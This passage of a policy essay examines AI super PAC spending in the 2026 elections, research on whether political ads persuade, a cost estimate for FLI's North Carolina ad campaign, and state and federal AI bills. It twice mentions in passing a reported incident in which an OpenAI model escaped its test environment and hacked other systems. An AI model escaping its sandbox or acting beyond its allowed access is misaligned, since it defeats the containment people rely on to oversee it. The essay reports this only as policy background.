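Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the 2026 primaries. By Stan's slightly higher figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future spent about as much against this one House candidate as FLI was prepared to spend on its whole campaign.

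Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. The defeat kept Bores out of Congress, but Leading the Future gained very little if it wanted a friendlier representative.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the attacks backfired. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

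Calvin is not a neutral observer, since Encode supports AI regulation and has received funding from FLI. His account is plausible, but Bores also had about $15 million of outside support, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the backlash. Bores lost even though his side spent almost twice as much, so the race is poor evidence that money decides primaries. The spending may still have mattered, since he might have lost by much more without the outside support, or won without the attacks.

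Leading the Future may also have wanted to warn other legislators. A state representative who sees $8 million spent to defeat the sponsor of an AI bill might decide not to sponsor one. That effect would be hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. At least one legislator, Doug Fiefia, was undeterred. Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressured to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate primary the same week, after attacking AI super PACs by name, and said he would keep working on the issue.

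### What happened in November?

AI super PACs became much more cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI systems that "no one asked for." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

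The largest expenditure on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures around the country.

In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, according to a Fortune count cited by Stan. Public First overstated AI's role when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. In an election like that, Republicans in close races tend to lose regardless of who pays for their ads. The Republicans Public First supported also did badly,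 presumably not because voters objected to AI safeguards.

The South Carolina result is more suggestive, since a Democrat made the data centers part of her case and won in a state that usually elects Republicans. But one race can't show how many votes the nickname changed. Anger about data centers also isn't the same as support for testing chatbots before release, since a voter may just want a lower electricity bill.

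AI super PACs supporting and opposing regulation spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Five percent of that, about $4 million, went to contested general elections, and the South Carolina race may account for most of it. Most of the rest went to primaries and to general elections whose winners were never in much doubt.

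Those safe seats make it easy for a super PAC to look successful. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, on which AI groups modeled their own, boasted after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) split the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. White found the same pattern for AI super PACs. Their candidates won all the safe races, but most of the money the PACs spent in competitive races went toward backing candidates who lost.

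White's *Election results* reports, for example, that the crypto and AI super PACs together spent $512,385 supporting Josh Gottheimer in a solidly Democratic New Jersey seat and $150,000 supporting Benjamin Cline in a solidly Republican Virginia seat. Both won, but they were incumbents in safe seats, so it would be silly to credit either victory to the money.

In safe seats, the primary often decides who goes to Congress, so money spent on it can matter a great deal. Super PACs spent about $2.8 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, all but $5,000 of it on the primary. A fair scorecard therefore has to count primaries and general elections separately.

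A super PAC can also have good reason to support a candidate who would have won anyway, since the candidate will be in Congress the following year and may remember who helped. Leading the Future supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, and in October it told Curi that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. If it spent the money to build that coalition, the votes on a national AI law would be a much better test of whether the spending worked than the election results.

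## Can advertising of this kind change opinions or laws?

FLI doesn't appear to have published any evaluation of Protect What's Human, so the best evidence comes from research on similar ads. That research suggests that FLI's ads changed few minds about regulation and that most of those changes faded within weeks. The ads could still have influenced laws in other ways, but there is less evidence for that.

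FLI had two goals at the launch. Hardin wrote that the campaign would "rally people across the country" behind regulation and push for federal and state safety rules. Cardinal & Pine (2026) described the North Carolina ads as an attempt to convince state lawmakers that time was running out. An ad that persuades hardly any voters might still worry a legislator, so the campaign's effects on public opinion and on law need separate evidence.

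### Experiments with candidate ads

The experiment most like FLI's television campaign took place in Texas in January 2006, when Governor Rick Perry was running for re-election. Perry's campaign let a team including the political scientist Alan Gerber randomly choose when his ads would start and how heavily they would run in 18 media markets (areas served by the same television stations). Much like "Hands", the main ad showed sweeping landscapes and ordinary people and appealed to pride.

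The researchers surveyed voters every day. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in weeks when the ads aired. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio ads had no significant effect.

The later estimate in Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so a modest effect may have lasted. But they also looked at other campaigns that contacted voters early and measured the results again later, and found no sign of lasting persuasion there either.

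Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, in which canvassers talked to voters at their doors. In general elections, campaign contact within two months of election day persuaded about one voter in 800, and at most about one in 175. Most of these experiments tested mail, phone calls or canvassing. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of television ads was zero, but they had much less evidence for it.

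Researchers can test many more ads by showing them to people in a survey. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch either one or two of 49 real campaign ads or a car insurance ad. On average, a campaign ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The effects were about equally small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack ads and positive ones.

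Campaigns have found somewhat larger effects when testing their own ads. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid the technology company Swayable to run 146 randomized experiments on 617 ads. The average ad raised support for the favored candidate by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 1.2 points in other 2020 races. Ads were often 50% more or less effective than average, but their tone, emotion and messenger did little to predict which would do best. FLI therefore could not reliably tell whether "Hands" or "Wisdom" was the better ad without testing both.

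Survey experiments probably overstate the effect of television ads, because respondents watch the whole ad and answer questions immediately afterwards, while people at home may not be paying attention.

### Would an ad about an issue work better?

Most of this research is about candidates because campaigns pay for most political ads and elections give researchers a clear result to measure. But opinions of candidates are unusually hard to change. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the time a general election approaches, voters know each candidate's party and have heard most of what they care to remember, so another ad gives them little reason to switch.

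AI regulation doesn't have a party label the way a candidate does, and few voters have thought about the details. The best evidence that this makes voters easier to persuade comes from ballot measures, where they decide on a policy directly. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact moved votes on these measures by about 3.2 points on average, though none of the experiments tested television ads.

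Longer arguments can change opinions more. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading an op-ed moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. An op-ed has room for facts and reasons that may be new to readers. "Hands" contains very little of either, so I expect it to change opinions less than an op-ed would, even among viewers who pay attention.

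The campaign also has little room to change opinions, because about four in five people already prefer some regulation.

### Randomized tests of messages about AI

In the largest relevant experiment, which was about AI and jobs, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly assigned people to read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictional politician, or to read nothing. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

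Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The 6.7-point increase is large compared with the effects of candidate ads, but respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which television stations can't require of viewers.

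The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but this conclusion is a little too broad, since only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. The result is still discouraging for FLI, which needs people to act. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did.

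The effect on opinion didn't last either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened in between and may have masked a small lasting effect.

In June 2026 researchers ran an experiment with video, which is closer to FLI's medium. According to its registration, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions and measured outcomes including their support for AI regulation. The researchers don't appear to have published the results.

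Focus groups offer weaker evidence, but they can suggest why a message fails. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions that summer in which people recorded their reactions to a script as they heard it. In July, warnings from AI company leaders persuaded liberals that AI could be catastrophic but didn't persuade conservatives. In August, the script described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and many participants were horrified. Engagious credits the real example with a large persuasive effect. That is plausible, but the sessions had no control group, and other parts of the script changed too.

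The conservatives were also more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. If that is true of conservatives generally, "regulate AI" is a poor slogan for them. FLI could ask for something more specific, such as independent testing, though the lobbying rules limit how far it can go. But the message that AI is "dehumanizing" did well with both liberals and conservatives, which is encouraging for a campaign called Protect What's Human.

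### What might $1.2 million have bought in North Carolina?

A rough estimate of how many minds the ads changed needs four numbers:

minds changed = (budget ÷ cost per viewing) ÷ viewings per person × effect

FLI hasn't published what it paid for airtime, but $40 per thousand viewings is a plausible price for a 60-second ad across television and streaming. At that price, the $1.2 million would buy 30 million viewings if all of it went on airtime. If each person reached saw an ad ten times, the campaign would have reached 3 million people, or about a third of the state's adults.

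The table uses three possible effects. The lowest is close to Kalla and Broockman's estimate for general elections, the middle one is typical of the survey experiments, and the highest is about the effect Perry's ads had while they were on the air.

| Effect on people reached | Minds changed while the ads ran | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 3,000 | $400 |
| 1 percentage point | 30,000 | $40 |
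| 5 percentage points | 150,000 | $8 |

The estimate depends most on the size of the ad's effect, because the highest plausible value is fifty times the lowest. Halving the cost per viewing to 2 cents would raise the middle estimate to 60,000, and doubling it to 8 cents would lower it to 15,000, which is only a fourfold range. The number of viewings per person matters less than it seems to, because showing the ad to fewer people more often probably has a larger effect on each of them.

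The highest estimate is optimistic. J-PAL puts the cost of the heaviest advertising in Texas at about $3 million a week for an electorate of 14 million, or 21 cents per voter. Adjusted for inflation, FLI's entire North Carolina budget would have bought roughly 40% as much advertising per adult as Perry's campaign could buy in one week. Even the middle estimate would be hard to reach. If 80% of the people reached already supported regulation, changing 30,000 minds would require persuading one in 20 of the rest.

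These figures all cover the period when the ads were running. If the effect halved every week, 30,000 changed minds would become fewer than 2,000 after a month and about 120 after two. For a legislative vote in the summer, the effect's duration would therefore matter even more than its initial size.

Sign-ups may be more valuable than changed minds. If one in 1,000 of the people reached signed up for FLI's alerts, and one in ten of those later called a legislator, North Carolina's lawmakers would get 300 calls. That is fewer than two each if the calls were spread evenly across the legislature's 170 members, but they would be hard to miss if most went to members of one committee. Both rates are guesses, but FLI must know how many people signed up and could replace the first with a real figure.

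### Could the ads influence a law without changing many minds?

The campaign could have an effect by making people who already favor regulation care more about it. Ads do seem able to raise interest in politics. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* used household television records and found that people who had just seen a campaign ad watched a few more minutes of news over the following day. That is a small change, but FLI starts from a low base, since so few voters name AI as a top issue.

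Even hostile ads can draw attention to a policy. *(How) did attack advertisements increase Affordable Care Act enrollments?* found that states with more spending on negative ads in the 2014 midterm campaign had higher enrollment under the health care law. In its experiment with 300 people, attack ads made viewers curious enough to look for more information, which tended to increase their support for the law. The state figures are only a correlation, and states with more attack ads may have differed in other ways. But if the result is right, the AI industry's ads against state laws might have helped FLI by increasing support for regulation.

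Getting people to call their legislators is a more direct way to influence laws, and good experimental evidence supports it. In Michigan, one of FLI's five states, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it, a much bigger effect than any ad in the experiments above had on voters. But no industry lobbies against anti-bullying bills, and a legislator who has already heard from Google or Meta might be harder to persuade.

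For FLI, any effect of this kind would have had to come through its alerts.

Ads can also signal to politicians that an issue has money behind it. The famous example is the "Harry and Louise" campaign of 1993 and 1994, in which a couple at their kitchen table worried about President Bill Clinton's health care plan. The Health Insurance Association of America spent roughly $15 million to $20 million on the campaign. Support for the plan fell from nearly 60% to about 40% in less than a year, and Congress never passed it.

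Many politicians and journalists concluded that the ads had killed the plan. Researchers have been more divided. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, argued at the time that the ads had little effect on the public. Darrell West and colleagues likewise thought the ads mattered mainly because people in Washington believed they were working. Other researchers have since argued that the ads did shift public opinion. The question is hard to settle because the insurers didn't choose where to run the ads at random, and because the plan had many other problems. It was long and complicated, Republicans and many employers opposed it, and Democrats disagreed among themselves.

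The White House also helped make the ads famous. Hillary Clinton attacked them in a speech in November 1993, and news programs then showed them to people who would not otherwise have seen them. In 1994 Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee handling the plan, reportedly offered the insurers concessions if they stopped airing the ads while the committee deliberated. If so, the ads gave the insurers bargaining power whether or not they had persuaded many viewers.

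Protect What's Human can't be expected to do the same. The Harry and Louise ads attacked a particular plan, and the insurers could offer to stop running them. FLI's ads had no obvious target, and as a charity FLI can't spend against a legislator who ignores them. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one, because a bill that fails at any stage usually dies. This helps FLI when it opposes federal preemption but makes it harder to get new safety rules adopted in a state.

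### How could FLI find out whether the ads worked?

Testing whether the ads changed opinion would require choosing at random who sees them. Comparing polls in the five states before and after February wouldn't be enough, because news about AI was changing opinion everywhere in 2026, and FLI may have chosen states where people were already becoming more worried.

The ads' effect is probably too small to detect by randomizing when they start in each media market, as the Texas experiment did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 80% to 81%, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group, even if everyone in one group had seen the ads. If only a third had seen them, the average effect would be a third as large and researchers would need nine times as many people, about 225,000 per group. Differences between media markets would increase the number further.

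Testing persuasion in a survey would be much cheaper. FLI could randomly assign people to watch "Hands", "Wisdom" or an unrelated ad, then question them immediately, a week later and two months later. Asking participants for their views beforehand could roughly halve the number needed. The questions should cover how important people think AI is and whether they would support independent testing if it delayed new products, since nearly everyone already agrees with vaguer statements. Simulations based on the Swayable tests suggest that campaigns should often spend more than a tenth of their media budget on experiments like this, and a tenth of FLI's would be up to $800,000.

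A survey can't show what people do at home, so FLI should also randomize where it places its online and streaming ads. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did this with digital ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times. They randomly chose which precincts would get the ads, compared the election results, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote. FLI has no election result to compare, but it could count sign-ups by ZIP code, which would cost almost nothing and wouldn't depend on what people tell a pollster.

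To measure the effect on laws, FLI could randomly choose which legislators to name in its action alerts to supporters, as Bergan and Cole did with phone calls. North Carolina's 170 legislators are too few, because the experiment would reliably detect only an effect of about 21 points or more. With the 792 legislators in all five states, it could detect an effect of about 10 points. But all five legislatures would have to vote on similar bills, and FLI would have to leave half of their members alone.

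## What did the five states and Washington do after the ads began?

Iowa and Maine passed laws on AI in the months after FLI's ads began on 9 February 2026. Kentucky's main bills all failed, and those in Michigan and North Carolina were still pending in the spring. Congress passed no general AI law, although members had proposed some strong measures by December. Legislators had introduced many of the state bills before the first ad ran, and several states outside the five went further than any of them.

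| State | Bill | Subject | Outcome or last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | SF 2417 | Chatbots and minors | Became law |
| Iowa | HF 2635 | Health insurers' use of AI | Became law |
| Iowa | HF 2690 | Data centers' water and energy use | Died without a House vote |
| Kentucky | HB 227 | Minors on social media and, at first, AI companions | Passed the House 96–0, died in the Senate |
| Kentucky | HB 455 | AI in therapy | Passed the House 88–7, died in the Senate |
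| Kentucky | HB 593 | Data centers' electricity costs | Passed the House 90–8, died in the Senate |
| Maine | LD 2162 | Minors' access to humanlike chatbots | Died when the session ended |
| Maine | LD 2082 | AI in mental health care | Became law |
| Maine | LD 307 | Pause on large data centers | Passed, but the governor vetoed it |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Safety duties for large AI developers | In a House committee in March |
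| Michigan | SB 760 | Children's companion chatbots | Passed the Senate, pending in the House in June |
| North Carolina | S 963 | Chatbot licensing, safety and privacy | In a Senate committee in May |
| North Carolina | Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centers and energy | Passed the House in June |

### Iowa

Iowa's chatbot bill started in the Senate on 13 January, almost four weeks before the ads began, according to FastDemocracy's *SSB 3011* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *AI safeguards for minors bill awaits governor's signature* (2026) reported that both chambers passed it unanimously. The Office of the Governor of Iowa (2026) announced in early May that Kim Reynolds had signed it.

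The enrolled text of Iowa's *Senate File 2417* applies from 1 July 2027. Companies will have to tell minors that they are talking to AI, with a permanent label or with reminders at least every three hours. They must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human, producing sexual images for minors or role-playing a romance between an adult and a child. They also need a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services, and they can't give minors points at unpredictable intervals to keep them chatting.

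The Iowa law is a real child-safety law, but it falls far short of the one FLI wants. It doesn't require independent testing of chatbots. Families can't sue under it, and civil penalties are capped at $500,000 per company, although the attorney general can recover actual damages if they are higher. FLI's model bill would allow far larger penalties. The Iowa law's special protections for minors apply only to users the company knows or is reasonably certain are under 18, which gives companies some reason not to find out users' ages.

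A House bill was much tougher at first. *Iowa House bill would regulate chatbots* (Hanson, 2026) described a version that would have required a reminder every half hour and allowed fines of up to $100,000 for each failure. Lawmakers were already planning to narrow it in January. The law that passed sets the penalty at $1,000 per violation, so if the ads put any pressure on legislators, it wasn't enough to keep the harsher terms.

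Reynolds signed a second law on 13 May. Under it, Iowa insurers may use AI for a first review when a doctor asks them to approve a treatment, but may not deny, delay or downgrade the request based on AI alone, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). At least seven other states, all outside FLI's five, also limited insurers' use of AI in 2026.

Iowa did less about data centers. A bill that would have required data center owners to report the centers' water use drew many amendments in March, but the House never voted on it.

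### Kentucky

Kentucky's House passed three relevant bills by huge margins, and all three died in the Senate.

Matt Lockett, a Kentucky Republican, filed HB 227 on 7 January. The original bill would have required children to have a parent's verified consent for an account on a social media or AI companion platform, and would have let families sue companies that broke the rules. On 18 February, nine days after the ads started, a House committee removed AI companions from the bill, according to the Kentucky Legislature's *House Bill 227* (2026). The House then unanimously passed the remaining social media provisions.

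Lockett blamed Meta for the bill's failure, telling the Kentucky Lantern that the company's lobbying "kicked into high gear" after the House vote. Kentucky Lantern's *KY bill regulating kids' social media had bipartisan support, AG backing* (2026) put Meta's lobbying spending during the session at around $5,600, which also covered other bills. If Lockett is right, a few thousand dollars of lobbying had more effect than the $100,000 or more that FLI had promised to spend in the state. Senator Lindsey Tichenor said instead that complicated bills often take several years, and she offered to champion this one in the Senate next time. The AI provisions never reached the Senate, so Meta can't have blocked them there.

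Kentucky's HB 455 would have limited how licensed therapists use AI and stopped companies from offering therapy unless a licensed professional provided it. The House passed it on 23 February, after removing a ban on AI interacting directly with clients (Kentucky Legislature, *House Bill 455*, 2026). The Senate took no action on it after 24 February.

The data center bill came closest to passing. HB 593 would have made large data centers pay for the power lines and other infrastructure they needed, to keep those costs off other customers' electricity bills. When the bill stalled in the Senate, its supporters added the language to another bill, but a House committee removed it on the last day of the session. The sponsor of HB 593, Josh Bray, said that Google, Meta and Amazon were on board, according to Kentucky Public Radio's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative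 session closes* (2026). The known opponent was the state's largest electric utility, so FLI's account of Silicon Valley money blocking ordinary Americans doesn't fit this case very well.

### Maine

Maine's chatbot bill, LD 2162, had its public hearing on 17 February, eight days after the ads began. The bill would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots and other chatbots with humanlike features. The Maine Wire (2026) reported that its sponsor, the Democrat Lori Gramlich, told the committee that for a depressed or bullied child a chatbot "can feel safer and more accessible than a parent, teacher or clinician". The ad "Wisdom" raises a similar worry, but Gramlich could easily have arrived at it without the ad, since teenagers' use of chatbots had been in the news for two years.

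The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, testified against the bill, warning that it would limit access to useful tools and leave developers unsure what the law required (CCIA, 2026). The Senate voted 20–14 for the bill on 9 April, but it died without final passage when the legislature adjourned on 29 April, according to LegiScan's *ME LD2162* (2026). The bill may have failed because of its cost to the state, which the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for Bill as Amended by Committee Amendment* estimated at $437,081 in 2027–28.

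Maine passed a law on AI in mental health care, LD 2082, which Governor Janet Mills signed on 13 April. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) explained in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks but may not let it make treatment decisions or communicate with patients on its own. They also need a patient's consent before using AI to record a session. The law regulates therapists, so it does not protect a teenager who uses ChatGPT as a therapist.

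The biggest fight was over data centers. The legislature voted to stop issuing permits for those larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, which would have been the first statewide freeze in the country. Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April, objecting that it made no exception for a $550 million project in Jay, a town that had lost hundreds of jobs when its paper mill closed. The House upheld the veto five days later, according to Stateside's *2026 Maine Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2026). Mills did sign a bill that excluded data centers from two business tax breaks, and she set up a council to study data centers.

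Mills was running for the US Senate at the time, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) noted that nearly every Democratic legislator had supported the freeze. An election year may make politicians listen more closely to voters, but some of those voters want the jobs.

### Michigan and North Carolina

Michigan's HB 4668 is the only bill in the table aimed at the most powerful AI models. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it in June 2025, more than seven months before the ads began. It covers large developers of foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Gander Newsroom reported the spending thresholds as $100 million a year on developing such models and $5 million on an individual model.

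These developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities and follow a written plan for preventing "critical risk", which means killing or seriously harming more than 100 people, or causing more than $100 million in damage. The bill would also protect certain employees, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025). FLI's own catastrophe bill would mostly make developers pay after a disaster, so Lightner's bill would do more to prevent one.

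Michigan's HB 4668 had made little progress. The House referred it to the Communications and Technology Committee on 19 March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668*. The state Senate moved faster on child safety. It passed SB 760, which covers companion chatbots, on 29 April, but the bill was still pending in the House in June, according to Ungovr, a site that tracks AI laws. Michigan legislators had also introduced a bill to pause data center construction until April 2027.

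North Carolina is the only state where FLI's spending is public, at $1.2 million. On 30 April, Senator Jim Burgin, a Republican, filed S 963, which would create a licensing system for chatbots and add safety and privacy rules. FLI had been calling for licensing of the most powerful AI systems since 2023, but the bill's licensing plan did not originate with the ads. A North Carolina bill from 2025, reproduced by LegiPlex, has the same "Chatbot Licensing Act" with the same opening definitions. On 4 May the Senate sent S 963 to its Rules Committee, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026).

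Burgin filed the bill more than eleven weeks after the ads started. If their effect on opinion faded as quickly as that of most political ads, very little of it would have been left by then unless FLI was still buying airtime.

North Carolina's House passed its data center bill by 69–44 on 3 June. Only two Democrats joined the Republicans, making the vote much more partisan than those in Kentucky. Democrats did not particularly favor data centers. *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House* (Skibell, 2026) reported that the bill also offered help to coal-fired power plants and put the state's climate goal at risk. Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, supported the restrictions on data centers themselves.

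### States where the ads did not start

The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a modest Utah bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans covering risks such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that the White House had pressed Republican legislators to drop the bill. FLI's Jason Van Beek and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies attacked the White House's position in an op-ed. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, since its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was still promising in June to keep working on the issue.

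The Future of Life Institute told subscribers that the episode raised doubts about whether the White House would accept any state AI law. That was a fair worry in March, but Republican governors soon signed laws in Idaho, Nebraska, Tennessee and Iowa that regulate what chatbots tell their users. Utah's bill put duties on the largest developers and covered cyber risks, which was probably closer to what the White House wanted to stop states from regulating.

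The Idaho and Nebraska laws are especially useful for judging Iowa's. They are nearly identical to each other, and the summary of them by Silverboard and colleagues nearly fits Iowa's law too. All three cover "conversational AI", require disclosure and a procedure for suicidal users, and prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. All three take effect or begin to apply on 1 July 2027. Legislators in the three states most likely worked from a common draft. Oregon passed a stronger law on 6 April that lets people sue if they are harmed.

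Of the five states, Illinois went furthest in regulating the most advanced models. In July it enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. FLI has long wanted outsiders to check these companies' work, although an annual audit is weaker than a test that a model must pass before release. The law passed even though Illinois was one of the first two states where Meta spent money to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

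In Florida, FLI worked directly with the governor and didn't need a television campaign there to get that access. Tegmark joined Ron DeSantis's roundtable on AI policy early in the year, and DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on protecting children from AI. Tegmark was much blunter at the roundtable than the narrators of the ads. He said Sam Altman was telling him that his three-year-old son could either "put electrodes in his head or never get a job".

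New York and California also passed new laws in the autumn. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that New York had barred companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. The state can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks the rules. California's law requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Of the chatbot laws covered here, it is the most similar to FLI's child-safety bill.

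### Washington

Federal policy changed much less. In the spring, some White House officials had pressed for testing of advanced models, but in late October Levy still described Congress as "doing little" and noted that Trump had dismissed concerns about AI and warned states not to regulate it. That month the White House reached an accord with six AI companies, but it couldn't override state laws.

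By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
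- The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

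Schiff's bill most closely matches Aguirre's comparison with medicines. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow comes closest to FLI's larger aim, because a regulator could use it to hold back superintelligence without Congress passing an outright ban.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, whereas a year earlier the White House had ordered its advisers to draft a law that would. The proposals also wouldn't give companies the single national standard they have been asking for, so the industry has one less reason to accept them.

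Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will die, and its sponsors would have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until the middle of 2028, after the "year or two" that Aguirre gave the public before the launch.

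### How much credit can the ads take?

The ads probably had very little effect on the laws of 2026. The main reason to doubt their influence is timing. Iowa's chatbot bill, two of Kentucky's three bills and Michigan's developer bill all existed before 9 February, and North Carolina's licensing plan dated from 2025, so the ads couldn't have prompted any of them. They could still have affected the bills' progress, but the most successful bill, Iowa's, passed without a single vote against it. The ads can't have decided that vote, although they might have helped persuade leaders to schedule it.

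Extra pressure could have made a difference only in the Kentucky Senate and in the last days of Maine's session. The chatbot provisions failed in both states, and Kentucky's were no longer in the bill when it reached the Senate.

Sponsors gave other reasons for acting. Austin Harris, the Iowa Republican who introduced the House chatbot bill, cited people who had harmed themselves because of AI. Lockett cited his constituents and his own children, and Bray cited calls from residents of two counties where companies wanted to build data centers. None of them mentioned FLI's campaign in these remarks. Politicians rarely credit an advertisement for their votes, so the omission is only weak evidence that the campaign had no influence. But their explanations fit with other state actions against AI companies. Kentucky's attorney general had sued Character.AI in January, before the ads, and eight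 states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children and deception of adults.

A comparison with other states gives little evidence that FLI's ads led to legislation. At least five of the 45 states outside the initial campaign passed chatbot safety laws in 2026: California, Idaho, Nebraska, New York and Oregon. If each of FLI's five states had the same one-in-nine chance of passing such a law without any ads, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%. One law, in Iowa, is therefore roughly what one might have expected without the campaign. The list of other states is probably incomplete, and a higher share would make Iowa's law even less surprising. However, five states are too few to show a modest effect of the ads, even if there was one.

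The ads match the legislation on data centers even less closely. Opponents filled public meetings in Kentucky, and data center bills passed at least one chamber in three of the five states. Data centers were probably the AI issue on which voters pushed hardest, but the quoted narration of the ads doesn't mention them. FLI may have benefited from this opposition more than it contributed to it.

Some influence in Washington is harder to rule out, because the bills came later and the campaign was meant partly to show politicians that voters cared. But neither Trahan nor Schiff represents one of the five states. By the autumn, legislators also had frightening evidence about the models themselves, such as the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, and this gave them better reasons to regulate frontier AI than "Hands" did.

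The timing of FLI's own proposals also limited what the ads could achieve. The legislatures of Iowa, Kentucky and Maine had already finished for the year when FLI published its model bills on 24 July. Lockett plans to bring his bill back in 2027. That year will be FLI's first chance to ask legislators in those three states to pass a bill it wrote, or to ask Lockett to put AI companions back into his.
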